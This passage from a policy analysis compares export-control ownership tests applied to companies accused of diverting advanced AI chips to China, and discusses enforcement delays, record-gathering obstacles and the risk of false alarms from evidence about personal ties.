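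This is the easiest of the cases. The headquarters test would have flagged any attempt by Apex to buy advanced chips since 17 November 2023. The company register, or even the address, would have been enough to start the trace. The test would not have flagged Apex for renting chips until the remote-access rule took effect on 19 November 2026, four days before the listing.

No report says Alibaba was on a restricted list, so the 50% test would probably not have covered Apex. Listing Apex doesn't restrict Alibaba.

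Alibaba says that the listing is an error and that Apex never diverted restricted chips. Proof of who owns Apex can't settle whether it diverted them.

### The tests side by side

| Company | 25% stake | 50% chain | Headquarters of the ultimate parent | Control by other means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed, from late 2023 | Names Tan, with no link to the Chinese state | No listed owner reported | Not flagged through its current owner | Flags Huang, from company records or the 2025 interviews |
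| RiCloud AI | Yuxing InfoTech, probably, from company filings | Not covered, as an American company | Parent in China, but a domestic sale is not an export | Not needed |
| Aivres | Yes, on either account of its owners | Not covered, as an American company | Parent in China, but a domestic sale is not an export | Not needed |
| SkyVault's US entity | Too little known before the sale | Too little known before the sale | Japan, if SoftBank bought all of it | One former job, which is not enough |
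| Apex | Alibaba, from the company register | No listed owner reported | Flagged from November 2023 for purchases | Not needed |

### Speed, cost and false alarms

Finding a company's parent can take minutes, as it did with Apex, but acting on the result took much longer with Megaspeed. Nvidia kept Megaspeed as a partner for about 19 months after the November 2023 transfer, and BIS listed it another 17 months after that.

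The reasons for the second delay are disputed. American newspapers reported that the Commerce Department's inquiry stalled after Nvidia's general counsel contacted investigators in August 2025. *美商務部、司法部罕見聯合公布「Megaspeed」調查進度 駁不準確報導* (吳, 2026) reports that the joint statement presents the move to the Justice Department as a normal next step. On either account, better ownership records would not have prevented the delay.

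Tracing ownership is difficult partly because records are held in different countries. Singapore's police needed records from the places the servers came from and went to. Since July 2025 they have repeatedly asked American officials for help in getting information from the server maker Supermicro, and they say they have received little. A private seller has no power to demand such records.

Banks have more resources, but they may check the wrong company. JPMorgan and Citigroup lent money in 2025 to a data center operator that did business with Megaspeed, according to The Information's *How JPMorgan, Citi Missed Megaspeed Risks*. Even a perfect check of the borrower's owners would have missed the link to Megaspeed, because it was a business contact rather than a shareholder.

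A simpler approach, which requires no tracing, is to stop selling to a whole region. Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to four countries in Southeast Asia. This cuts off honest companies there as well as any smugglers.

Evidence about people or past owners carries a serious risk of false alarms. Suppose 100 cloud companies in the region buy advanced chips, and three of them smuggle some to China. Thirty have a Chinese former owner, investor or executive, including all three smugglers. Treating such links as proof of smuggling would catch all three smugglers but wrongly accuse 27 other companies.

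Several details in the coverage do not show who controls RiCloud. For example, the chief executive of RiCloud's parent reportedly has a degree from a Chinese military university, and the parent's chair used to work for a firm that had drawn security concerns in Australia. The parent's shares are much better evidence of control, regardless of the executives' backgrounds.

Alice Huang is not related to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, though a program that matched surnames would link them. They did have a personal relationship, but that is not evidence that either controlled the other's company. US intelligence agencies reportedly believe that Alice Huang passed information to Beijing, which China's embassy denies. Even if she did, that would not show that the Chinese government controlled the 50,000 chips.

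Empty offices are also ambiguous evidence. CBS News' *Megaspeed's vacant offices raise questions about ties to Nvidia and China* (2026) said that the company's unusual footprint was raising questions about whether it was a front for the Chinese government. But Chipco has no staff either, and its assets would go from nothing to about $2 billion on the day it bought its chips. Megaspeed claimed to run data centers, which requires staff, so its empty offices are more suspicious than Chipco's would be.
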